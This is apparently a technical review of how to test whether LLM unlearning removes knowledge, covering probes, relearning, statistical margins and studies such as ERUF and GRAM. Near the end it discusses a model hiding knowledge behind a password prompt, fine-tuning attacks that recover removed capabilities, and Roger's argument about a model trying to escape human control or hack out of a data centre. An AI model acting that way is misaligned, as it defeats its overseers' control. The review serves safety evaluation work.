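In **late output suppression**, the model computes the answer but blocks it late in its computation. It can still give the currency of Daniel Marsh's country, because that answer doesn't contain the blocked birthplace. Its performance on recognition tests depends on what the intervention blocks. If the intervention blocks the word "Gaborone", the model may still pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question. Shone and Dunlap found the reverse in some models, where the letter score collapsed but the correct text still ranked first. Xu and colleagues explain theoretically how small weight changes near the output layers can produce misleading signs of unlearning.

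**State disruption.** A question about the target sets off the disturbance, so most behavioural scores fall together, though a reasoning question without a trigger may escape it. The clearest sign is that a newly trained probe succeeds where an old one fails. *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026) reports this in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that was learning a series of tasks, without any unlearning. An intervention before one of the later tasks lowered the model's scores for written answers on earlier tasks by 80 to 82 points. New probes still separated the earlier classes nearly as well as in the normal run, but the normal run's probe did not. Real cases can also combine two rows of the table. In another of the paper's comparisons, a better output layer raised the score on the altered states from 23.8 to 61.8. The recovery was only partial,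 so both the states and the output layer had changed.

If an intervention removed the representation, every behavioural score and every new probe should fall to the reference model's level. A repair can restore the answer only by bringing in the information from elsewhere. Relearning results vary because the weights may still store the target. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), an intervention at a well-chosen layer reduced recall of the forget set to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi, measured at intermediate layers with the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to earlier hidden states. Because this is a single fixed readout, the result is consistent with removal but also with information that has moved to another direction.

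**General damage** means that the model fails on the target because the intervention impaired it broadly. When the same researchers intervened at layer 2, recall of material they wanted to keep fell from 30.05% to 3.47% in Hindi. Chew and colleagues found a similar pattern with NPO on Qwen, where the open-reply score fell from 59.5 to 10.6 on the targets and from 59.2 to 11.3 on the retained material. The tester therefore has to run each behavioural measure on retained items as well. Garbled replies are another sign of general damage. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) includes fluency in its definition of success, so that the model responds as if it had never heard of the concept.

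### Pairs that behaviour cannot separate

| Pair | When their behaviour looks the same | What can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Late output suppression and state disruption | The suppression also blocks recognition and reasoning | Old and new probes, and a swap of output layers |
| State disruption and representation removal | Every test prompt sets off the disruption | New probes at many layers, and repairs that use only the altered model |
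| Representation removal with and without removal from the weights | Always | Relearning scored on held-out facts |
| Representation removal and general damage | The damage is confined to subjects that the tester did not include | Retained items close to the target |

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested several of these measures on small models that were set up so that it was known whether they held the facts. GPT-2 Small and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters learned the birthplaces of 108 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities. Reference models never learned 48 of those birthplaces. To make suppressed models, Kaleem used NPO to unlearn the same 48 but froze the lower layers, so the hidden states there stayed identical to those of the model that knew the facts.

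Behaviour barely distinguished the suppressed models from the reference, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55 on the training phrasings and at most 0.58 on paraphrases. The scoring took the most likely of the 12 cities as the model's answer, so the test covered recognition as much as free answering, and neither revealed the knowledge. New probes at the last layer reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89, and relearning, scored on people left out of the retraining, reached 0.65 to 0.80.

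Probes and relearning disagreed about ordinary unlearning methods. After RMU, probes of the Qwen model correctly identified 10% of the forgotten birthplaces, the same as for the reference model, but relearning separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.82. The location of the probes may explain part of this disagreement. RMU trained only the three blocks just before block 21, and the reported probes read block 21 and the last block. The states before the trained blocks were unchanged, and the logit lens found a partial trace in the middle layers. A tester who probed only late layers could have diagnosed representation removal while earlier states still held the birthplaces.

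The evidence on NPO is weaker. NPO's relearning AUROC on Qwen was 0.58 to 0.61, and with 48 people in each group, the standard error for an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.06. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one of the three reference models, so we don't know how much the references would have differed from each other.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classifies RMU and NPO as erasure because no prompt, password or trigger restores the capability. Its internal readout, which was not used in that classification, also fell to the level of unknown items. The paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can relearn some of the knowledge. Its disagreement with Kaleem is mostly about the word "erasure". Both findings fit the table's description of representation removal, at the layers the readouts covered, with fast relearning.

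A diagnosis made on one model does not necessarily hold for another. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) uses surface and internal scores together to classify unlearning outcomes into three types. Its unlearning method achieved the desired type on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but produced "obfuscation" in some smaller reasoning models and "instability" in others.

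### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer claims to have removed the birthplaces of 400 fictional authors, including Marsh. The tester compares the original model, the unlearned model and a reference model trained without the birthplaces.

| Measure | Original | Unlearned | Reference | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answering | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Recognition, by letter | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
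| Existence, as d′ | 3.03 | 2.49 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning (currency of the country) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Reconstruction from the first letter | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| New probe, final hidden state | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Free answering with the original output layer | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Held-out birthplaces after relearning | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The model keeps 0.89 of the original's advantage in recognition, (0.85 − 0.26) / (0.92 − 0.26), but only 0.02 in free answering, (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03). The free-answering result alone would support the developer's claim, but the model also confirms the right city, rejects wrong ones and uses the birthplace to find a currency, and it fails only when it has to write the city's name.

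That leaves refusal and late output suppression. The tester finds that the model usually names a wrong city instead of declining. The tester then starts each reply with "Daniel Marsh was born in the city of". A comparison model trained only to refuse completes 81% of these correctly, because the opening takes it past the point where it would have declined, while the unlearned model completes 6% correctly.

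The internal measures show that the final hidden state still carries the birthplace and that the original output layer turns that state into the right answer, so the block is in the output layer itself. Accuracy on retained authors is unchanged, which rules out general damage. The diagnosis is late output suppression. The developer can say that the model rarely states these birthplaces in reply to the tested prompts, but not that the intervention removed the knowledge.

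Averaging the eight values of R would be a mistake. The average is 0.68, and a model that kept 68% of its advantage on every measure would have the same average but a different diagnosis.

Different internal scores would change the conclusion. Suppose all five behavioural scores had fallen to the reference level, new probes at every layer scored 0.59 and no repair worked, but relearning still raised the score on the held-out birthplaces to 0.88. The hidden states would then no longer contain the birthplaces, as far as these tests could tell, but the weights would still store them.

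### When a score near chance is evidence of absence

Suppose an unlearned model answers 27 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Guessing would give about 25, so the result looks like complete forgetting. But the 95% interval for its true accuracy, by Wilson's method, runs from about 19% to 36%. If the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, and so

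k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

At 36%, k is about 0.15. The score is compatible with knowing nothing and also with knowing 15 of the 100 answers.

Showing that knowledge is absent requires a separate test. Before scoring the unlearned model, the tester sets a limit on how much surviving knowledge is acceptable, and accepts the claim of absence only if the data rule out more than that. For recognition in the constructed example, a limit of R = 0.10 allows a difference of 0.10 × (0.92 − 0.26), or 0.066, between the unlearned model and the reference.

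Suppose a different intervention brings recognition down to 0.27, against 0.26 for the reference. With 100 questions per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.062, so the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is 0.01 + 1.645 × 0.062, or 0.11. That exceeds the margin of 0.066, so the test is inconclusive. With 400 questions per model, the limit is 0.061 and the model passes. Even then, a model equal to the reference would fail almost a third of the time, and reducing that to a fifth of the time takes about 550 questions. The calculation treats the margin as exact and uses a single reference model. If several reference models differ among themselves, the interval has to be wider.

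The test also needs a lower limit, because a model that lacks the knowledge would not score far below the reference. On Qwen, the mean log-probability of the correct city was −11.4 nats for Kaleem's reference model and about −70 for the suppressed models. On both architectures, every unlearned model gave the forgotten answers much less probability than the reference did. Part of the drop was general, since NPO also lowered the probability of answers about people whom no model had learned about. It is also unclear whether the correct city's probability fell further than those of the other eleven cities. Still, a model that had never read about these people would not give their birthplaces unusually low probabilities, so such low values are an easily measured warning of active suppression.

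An average can fall within the margin even when a few facts remain intact. With R = 0.10 on 400 birthplaces, the model could know about 35 of them perfectly. If each item is dangerous by itself, the tester should also list the items the model repeatedly gets right and retest them with new wording.

The chance of a wrong diagnosis depends on how the measures are combined. If the claim that knowledge was removed requires every measure to pass its own test for absence, a 5% error rate on each test keeps the chance of wrongly accepting the claim at or below 5%. If any single positive result counts as a sign of surviving knowledge, eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 34% of models with none of the knowledge left. Running each test at about the 0.6% level brings that down to 5%.

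The tester should also check that an untouched reference model can pass. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that only 3 of 820 candidate models met three fixed thresholds at once, and attributes this to the thresholds rather than the unlearning methods.

### Errors that imitate forgetting or recovery

Graders often score a refusal as forgetting. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* uses a judge prompt for retained questions that requires "NO" if the model has forgotten the fact, refuses to answer or contradicts it. That is reasonable for deciding whether a user would get the fact, but a diagnosis must distinguish the three outcomes. If a model gives stock replies but still recognizes the correct answers at a high rate, the grader has mistaken a refusal for forgetting. Graders can avoid this by marking each reply as correct, refused, wrong or incoherent.

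A false answer trained into the model can also look like ignorance. If the developer trained the model to say that Marsh was born in Lima, it will give that answer almost every time, whereas a reference model asked 20 times should spread its guesses over many cities. The false answer also distorts recognition tests. When Lima is among the options, the model may choose it so often that it scores below chance, even if it would correctly pick Gaborone from a list without Lima. The tester should run the test both with and without Lima.

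Several measures can agree because they share a format. The sign of this error is that scores are similar within a format but differ between formats. Chew and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 2.5% when the target appeared in a picture, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when the question named the same target in text. Picture questions alone, however many, would have indicated that the knowledge was gone. Wording can mislead in a similar way. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* found that many models matched a retrained reference on the phrasings used in training but not on new paraphrases. Testing on the new paraphrases ruled out 77–87% of the candidates produced by gradient ascent, NPO and a related method.

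Standard benchmarks can easily miss damage to retained knowledge because they sample so little of it. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* generated questions both near the forgotten material and further from it, and found losses of harmless knowledge in up to 98.7% of its test cases. That is the highest figure from a search designed to find failures, so it doesn't estimate how much damage an ordinary user would encounter. But it shows why a stable MMLU score can't rule out general damage as the explanation for low scores near the target.

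Apparent recovery can also be false. Samanta and colleagues tried to restore a suppressed feature B in their small network by replacing each negative score with its absolute value. The B output rose, but it rose more when B was absent, and the AUROC was 0.159. A tester who used only inputs containing B would have reported a successful restoration. Multiple-choice scores can mislead in a similar way. The LessWrong post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes fine-tuning six unlearned models on school mathematics problems. Five then scored higher on WMDP, but when the researchers read the recovered answers, only 40–47% looked genuine. Others came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text. One model's MMLU score also rose, which suggests a general improvement.

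### Choosing after seeing the results

A tester who tries many layers, probes and configurations and reports only the best result can produce a convincing pattern from noise. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) show how large this effect can be by repeating their measurements on questions they had not used to choose the best result.

One method gives different users different configurations of the same model by cutting back selected parts of its layers. The full model remains available to other users, so no configuration removes anything from the weights. A configuration is called a "gate" if it removes the capability from the hidden state and a "filter" if it only withholds the answer, so "gate" here means the opposite of output gating.

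The masking gap helps distinguish removed knowledge from blocked output. It is the accuracy above chance of a probe of the final hidden state, minus the accuracy above chance of the model's own answers. If the probe is 30 points above chance and the answers are 2 points above, the gap is 28 points. Each configuration is then plotted on a plane between a pure-gate edge, where the answers and the probe fall together, and a pure-filter edge, where only the answers fall. The largest possible gap was measured by shuffling the full model's scores for the four answer letters after it had finished computing, which spoils the answers but leaves the hidden states unchanged.

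The researchers divided every benchmark into halves A and B before measuring anything. They searched for good configurations on A and scored them once on B. The table shows their chosen configurations of Qwen3-1.7B on the three WMDP subjects.

| Subject | Fall in accuracy, A | Fall in accuracy, B | Masking, as share of a pure filter, A | Masking, as share of a pure filter, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
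| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 11% | 13% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 53% | 7% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 points | −1.0 points | 15% | −5% |

On A, all three configurations fell between the edges of the range, 2.2 to 5.9 points from a pure gate. On B, only biology clearly fell between them. Cybersecurity was indistinguishable from a pure gate, and chemistry fell outside the range, so Vanagas and colleagues withdrew the reading. The chemistry probe was also too weak to support much, since it scored only 34.3% on the full model, while the model's own answers were 47.8% correct.

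They also withdrew a proposed test for masking. They had predicted that if a configuration only masked an answer, the answer would tend to return when they combined that configuration with another. On A, the half used for selection, the correlation between the masking gap and the returning answers was 0.88 (p = 0.0001). On B, it was −0.39 (p = 0.19). They explain that selection had inflated both quantities on A, which made them correlate. A p-value calculated on the half used for selection doesn't account for this effect.

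Vanagas and colleagues still conclude that, within the limits of their probes, the chosen configurations remove knowledge rather than mask it. For biology, the percentages make this conclusion look safer than it is, because they compare a small fall in accuracy with a filter that hides the entire capability. The full model was 40.1 points above chance on B. If the pure filter's gap is about that large, 13% of it is about 5 points. Accuracy fell by only 3.8 points, so masking could account for the whole fall. The knowledge could also still be read by probes after every altered part of the model, including at the end. The model was still about 36 points above chance on biology, so there was little, if any, removal to classify on the plane.

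## The standard a claim of removal should meet

Vanagas and colleagues could withdraw two of their findings because they kept half of their questions out of the search for good configurations. Few claims of removal come with that much evidence for a reader to check.

A search found no official standard that sets a test or pass mark for removal. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *machine unlearning* as selectively removing the influence of particular training data, for example to take unwanted knowledge out of a model or to honour a user's request, but it gives no way to check the result. It also uses one term for both untraining and the removal of a whole subject, although the two need different reference models.

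The International Organization for Standardization is developing *Implementation guidance on de-identification of data used in Machine Learning (ML)*. It covers identifying details in data, not what a trained model has kept. A proposal published by the Bureau of Indian Standards warns that unlearning is limited because people don't fully know which data a model contains. The most useful official guidance may be about statistics in general. A new NIST publication addresses benchmark reports that fail to quantify their uncertainty, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

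The grading below is therefore an argument from the published evidence, not an adopted norm.

### Four claims of rising strength

Each column lists what its claim needs in addition to everything in the columns to its left.

| | Not expressed | Not usable | Not carried | Not stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not express the target | The model cannot use the target under the tested conditions | The hidden states do not carry the target | The weights do not store the target |
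| Measures | Written answers to new wordings, in several languages, some with the reply already begun | Recognition, existence, reasoning and reconstruction | New probes and decoders at every layer, and restoration from the altered states | Relearning, scored on held-out items |
| Comparison models | The original and a reference model | A refusal-only model | Several reference models and a random intervention | Reference models retrained in the same way |
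| Margin | Share of items revealed, against the reference | R on each measure | R for the best readout, on items not used to choose it | R on held-out items, or the saving in tokens |
| Retained abilities | Harmless questions on nearby subjects | The same measures on nearby items | Probes for facts the model should keep | Speed at learning unrelated new facts |
| Recovery budget | Prompts and samples per item | Hints, examples and length of written reasoning | Labelled examples and size of the probe | Tokens, steps, learning rates and kind of fine-tuning |

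A model cannot use or express knowledge that its hidden states do not carry, and the hidden states can carry only what the weights store or the prompt supplies. One reliable test failure therefore refutes the claim being tested and every stronger claim. If the altered model picks Daniel Marsh's birthplace far more often than the reference model does, its hidden states have not lost the fact, even if a probe fails to find it there. But a model that passes the hardest test still has to pass the easier ones, because a method such as RepNoise can make a model hard to retrain while leaving the knowledge in place.

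If a model only refuses to answer, its developer can honestly describe the knowledge as "not expressed". Gupta and colleagues got few answers by translating their questions but a great many by rewriting them repeatedly, so a claim that omits the number of attempts gives readers little information.

A claim that knowledge is "not usable" includes the words "under the tested conditions" because a disruption may depend on the prompt. If the claim is that knowledge is "not carried", it must name the layers it covers, unless the developer has probed every layer, including those before the edit.

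To support a claim that knowledge is "not stored", the tester should try to recover it with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. A comment on Roger's *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), a post that accompanied his paper with Deeb, reports that a method designed to resist tampering fails against LoRA.

Another commenter there argues that the relearning test may be too strict. If someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, what the model still knew might constrain the missing content so much that a little retraining would restore the rest. That can't happen with randomly chosen birthplaces, because nothing else the model knows indicates that a missing birthplace is Gaborone. For a novel, retraining a reference model that was never trained on the book shows how fast a model can learn the content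 without any hidden knowledge of it.

The margin should depend on how much harm the surviving knowledge could do, so it should be much tighter for dangerous recipes than for celebrity trivia.

### Claiming absence without proving it

No number of failed attempts proves that knowledge is absent. Siddiqui and colleagues list as an open problem how to certify that a capability is absent and has not merely failed to appear. The four claims do not need such a proof, because each one includes a limit and a budget.

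Suppose a model answers none of 400 randomly chosen questions correctly. With 95% confidence, its success rate on questions of that kind is below about 3/400, or 0.75%. If it answers none of 3,000 correctly, the limit is about 0.1%. This limit applies only to questions of the same kind. The discussion under Roger's post describes a model that fails to produce the target knowledge on most prompts but produces it when the prompt contains a password. Testing with ordinary questions would not reveal that knowledge, and the relearning test could also miss it if the method made the model resist fine-tuning.

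A claim of "not stored" should therefore come with a record of how the developer made the model. Such a record can sometimes be stronger evidence than any test, because if the birthplaces never appeared in the training data, the model had no source to learn them from. If the developer filtered the training data, the main uncertainty is how much the filter missed, which an auditor can estimate by reading a random sample of the documents it let through.

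### A checklist and a sample claim

- Define the target, and say whether the aim is to undo training on certain documents or to remove a subject.
- Choose one of the four claims and write down the result that would refute it.
- Identify the exact model, including any filter, adapter or removable module, and say which parts users receive.
- List the layers and weights that the intervention altered.
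- Fix the questions, scoring and margin before scoring the altered model, and keep some questions for a final test.
- Show that the tests find the target in the original and refusal-only models, and that an untouched reference model can pass.
- Report raw scores for every model as well as R, with intervals.
- Count correct, refused, wrong and incoherent replies separately.
- Run the same measures on retained items close to the target.
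- State the recovery budget: prompts, samples, labelled examples, retraining tokens and settings.
- List the items that the model still gets right, and retest them in new wordings.
- Name the tests that nobody ran.
- Repeat the tests after any further training.

A developer who had tested only the model's behaviour might write: "We tested the altered model on 400 birthplaces, with up to 20 samples per question. It kept less than 10% of the original model's advantage over five reference models (upper 95% limit) in tests of written answers, recognition, existence, reasoning and reconstruction. We did not probe or retrain it, so we make no claim about its hidden states or weights."

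### ERUF: a joint test that still reads the output

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* presents an unlearning method, ERUF, and a test that combines three scores. The researchers used ERUF mainly to make models forget eleven musicians and bands, including Beyoncé and Taylor Swift. For each one, they computed a direction by averaging the model's internal activity on prompts about that musician or band and subtracting the average for other prompts. While the model ran, a gate weakened the part of its internal state along this direction whenever that part was unusually large. They then trained a LoRA adapter to prefer the gated model's replies to the original's, with further penalties on the probabilities of the facts and of the musician's name, so that the model could run without the gate.

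The surface score is the share of replies that name the musician. The internal score, EL10, is the total probability the model gives to up to ten related words over the first ten tokens of its reply, divided by the same total for the original model. The utility score is the change in perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The paper calls the outcome attenuation if at most 5% of replies name the musician and EL10 is below 1, obfuscation if EL10 is above 1, and instability if more than 5% of replies name the musician.

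| Model and method | Replies with the name | EL10 | Change in perplexity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ERUF | 1.10% | 0.052 | −0.45% | Attenuation |
| Qwen 14B, ERUF | 0.52% | 0.035 | +1.99% | Attenuation |
| Qwen 8B, ERUF | 3.33% | 11.03 | −0.50% | Obfuscation |
| Llama 3B, ERUF | 0.00% | 3.06 | −0.44% | Obfuscation |
| DeepSeek 3B, ERUF | 45.6% | 15.39 | +2.15% | Instability |
| Llama 8B, SimNPO | 72.73% | 0.82 | +1.23% | Instability |

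The Llama 3B result shows why the joint test is useful. The model never named a musician, so it would have passed on the surface score alone, but it assigned the related words three times as much probability as before.

Passing the test means much less than "attenuation" suggests. EL10 is calculated from output probabilities, so a change near the output could lower it without changing the earlier hidden states. The training also acts directly on those probabilities. For Llama 8B, EL10 rose from 0.066 to 1.275 when the researchers dropped the penalty on the name, and to 1.098 when they dropped the penalty on the facts. The threshold is also lenient: a model that kept 99% of the original probability would pass. Over 30 tokens instead of ten, the probability of related words fell by only 30.8%.

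The paper compares hidden states only by how far they moved. On prompts about the musicians, the hidden states of the original and altered models had an average cosine similarity of about 0.96. They moved about six times as far as on harmless prompts, which shows that the change was selective, but they could still contain the information. The paper includes no probe to test for it.

Its best evidence comes from indirect questions about the musicians, using nicknames, descriptions, other languages and imitation conversations. On Llama 8B, these questions recovered something about the musician in 63.89% of cases before ERUF and 20.15% after. After ERUF, the rate was still 32.81% for prompts in other languages and 34.05% for prompts that pressed the model to answer. There is no reference model trained without text about these people, so the floor is unknown. If it is zero, R is 0.32. But a prompt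 that mentions a Detroit rapper and Slim Shady contains strong hints, and if such hints alone produced a rate of 15%, R would be 0.11.

On a separate benchmark covering four of the musicians, the altered model averaged 0.60 on fill-in-the-blank questions, down from 0.79. These scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, and again there is no floor to compare them with, but a model that scores this high has not clearly stopped expressing what it knows. The results for Llama 8B support a narrower claim than any of the four, which is that the model rarely names these musicians when someone asks about them plainly.

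The researchers did not retrain the model to see whether the knowledge came back. They acknowledge that aggressive fine-tuning might recover more, and they describe their results as operational evidence of attenuation, not a guarantee of deletion. The result also depends on the gate's settings. EL10 was about 0.06 at the default, but a more cautious setting and a more aggressive one both gave averages above 1. Testing the default on new people would show whether it works generally or only for these eleven.

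### GRAM: knowledge in a part that comes off

GRAM starts from a stronger position because it controls where the model learns the target during training. When the training text is about virology, the general weights and the virology module predict it together, and the module always learns from it. Anthropic's summary describes the general weights as frozen during these steps, but in the main experiment by Roland and colleagues, those weights also learned from about half of the batches on sensitive subjects. Training also drew on those subjects three or four times as often as their share of the data would imply. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that the general weights contain no virology, so the case for removal depends on the tests.

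The tests use a compute ratio. Let L(s) be the prediction loss, on one subject, of an ordinary model after s steps of training on all the data. Then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

A ratio of 0.6 means the tested model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Filtered models are the references.

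In a small experiment on children's stories, one forgotten topic had a ratio of 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. The ordinary model's ratio is 1 by definition, so R is (0.61 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or −0.11. GRAM was also slightly worse than filtering on general stories (0.94 against 0.96), which may account for part of the negative value. The filtered model had a ratio of 0.65 on a topic it never saw, which shows how much of this score comes from general skill.

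The larger experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens about each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One GRAM run replaced five runs on filtered data. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, even after fine-tuning, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training.

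GRAM's advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training data had no subject labels. The ratio for the forgotten subjects was then 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. The filtered model had learned the unlabelled virology as general text. The researchers think GRAM's virology module absorbed most of this text, as the reserved part did in Shilov and colleagues' bilingual model.

Roland and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning on only 512 sequences, about half a million tokens, which is one eightieth of the text on each subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens. Roland and colleagues say their test represents a limited attacker, and that fine-tuning on more text should partly recover the knowledge even from filtered models.

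The fine-tuning budget also affects how to read the results at different sizes. Between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, larger models recovered less after fine-tuning, relative to an ordinary model of the same size. But the training data grew with the models, while the budget stayed at half a million tokens. If the text on each subject grew in proportion to the parameters, the budget was only about one five-hundredth of that text for the largest model. The researchers expected recovery to shrink for this reason. They also trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so the results at those sizes include no measure of random variation.

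Text prediction is a broad measure, but it doesn't directly test whether a model can perform a task. Deleting a module raised the loss mostly on a small number of specialist words, so an average over all words could hide a few surviving facts. The researchers ran no recognition, reasoning or probe tests, and they don't know how the separation would be affected by instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

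The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that the knowledge is "not stored". After the module is deleted and the model is trained on half a million tokens of the removed subject, it predicts text on that subject about as well as a filtered model does. This is better evidence about the weights than there is for ERUF, but it doesn't show what either model could help someone do.

### When gating is enough

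A developer using GRAM can delete the virology module from a copy of the model that it releases, or keep the module on its own servers and switch it off for most users. In the second case, the server's weights still store the knowledge, and raising the module's strength from zero back to one fully restores the capability. Switching the module off therefore only blocks those users' access to the knowledge, although no prompt can switch it back on.

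Some people think a gate is all that a hosted model needs. A user who can only send text cannot train probes or repair hidden states, so that user can't get at knowledge behind a reliable gate. Gating also leaves neighbouring knowledge intact and lets the developer grant access to a vetted laboratory. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that some controls outside the model, such as restrictions on the tools it may call, can give firm guarantees, which training can't. In the discussion under the AI Alignment Forum post *unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, someone asks why refusal training isn't enough, and the person who replies concedes that suppression "would indeed be enough" if it were robust.

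The same reply also says that later changes to the model are likely to break the refusal mechanism. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers an explanation, hypothesizing that current unlearning methods add a single inhibitor that acts in certain contexts. Fine-tuning on a few of the forgotten facts would remove that inhibitor and bring back the rest, which would explain why Deeb and Roger recovered most of the held-out facts. Refusals and filters can also fail without retraining, and Roland and colleagues note that developers have to retune them for every release.

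People who download a model can fine-tune it and discard any filter around it. Siddiqui and colleagues consider control of the training data the most robust defence for released weights. They want developers to treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, the effort to make a model follow human intentions and values. Whether an answer is appropriate depends on context, so an attacker can present a harmful request as a lesson, whereas a limit on capability should hold in any context. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining controls on the data, the model and the deployed system, because each fails in different ways.

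Roger also argues for removal because the model itself might try to escape human control. A refusal is little protection if the model is the one deciding whether to refuse. He argues that a model with no knowledge of biology would find it hard to threaten people with a bioweapon, and that a model could hardly hack its way out of a data centre if 90% of the software vulnerabilities it knew were fake and it couldn't tell which. This argument applies even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. Roger doesn't test it, and the simplest version of teaching false facts failed in his experiments with Deeb. He also warns that false facts could mislead ordinary users.

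The two sides mostly disagree about who might try to recover the knowledge. For a hosted model that users can only send text to, "not expressed" is enough, provided that the developer tests the model against determined users and repeats the tests after every update. It is not enough if customers can fine-tune the model, even though the developer still holds the weights. If the weights are released, or if their theft is a serious risk, the claim has to be "not stored". For the danger Roger describes, the claim has to be at least "not usable", because a model could act on knowledge it never puts into words. If that model continues to train, the claim should be "not stored".

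### Targets that follow from permitted knowledge

A model that stores nothing about the target may still be able to work it out. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model can combine harmless facts into a dangerous capability. Roger notes that removal cannot stop a model from rediscovering forbidden information, reading it in the prompt, or applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, as when skills for a student security exercise help a criminal.

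Another objection is that removal would take useful knowledge with it. Siddiqui and colleagues call the strong version the "Futility of Removal", which holds that knowledge in a large model is so interconnected that nobody can take out one hazardous part without harming general reasoning. They reply that making recovery require more resources is worthwhile, because most attackers have limited resources. That is sensible, but it is a more modest aim than capability control as they define it, which is making a capability impossible to elicit. A claim with a stated recovery budget fits the more modest aim.

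Researchers can partly measure how far a subject overlaps with the rest of a model's knowledge. ERUF sometimes suppressed knowledge that the model was supposed to keep about related musicians, and it lowered accuracy by about 4 points on two of eight general benchmarks. In the GRAM experiments, filtered models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subject as both grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model predicts virology text mostly through general language skill, whereas a larger model relies more on knowledge of virology. If so, the subject becomes easier to separate as models grow.

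But they add that the larger models were better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. As models get larger, then, removal can become more complete relative to an ordinary model even though more ability remains, which is another reason to report the raw score as well as R.

Roger thinks the best candidates for removal are facts that are very hard to rediscover, such as much of virology or the details of the laboratory that runs the model. A model could probably rediscover common types of software vulnerability given enough time to think, but it would have to do much of that thinking in writing, where a monitor could catch it. He expects models to be able to rediscover more as they become more capable, and does not think removal would restrain a radically superintelligent system.
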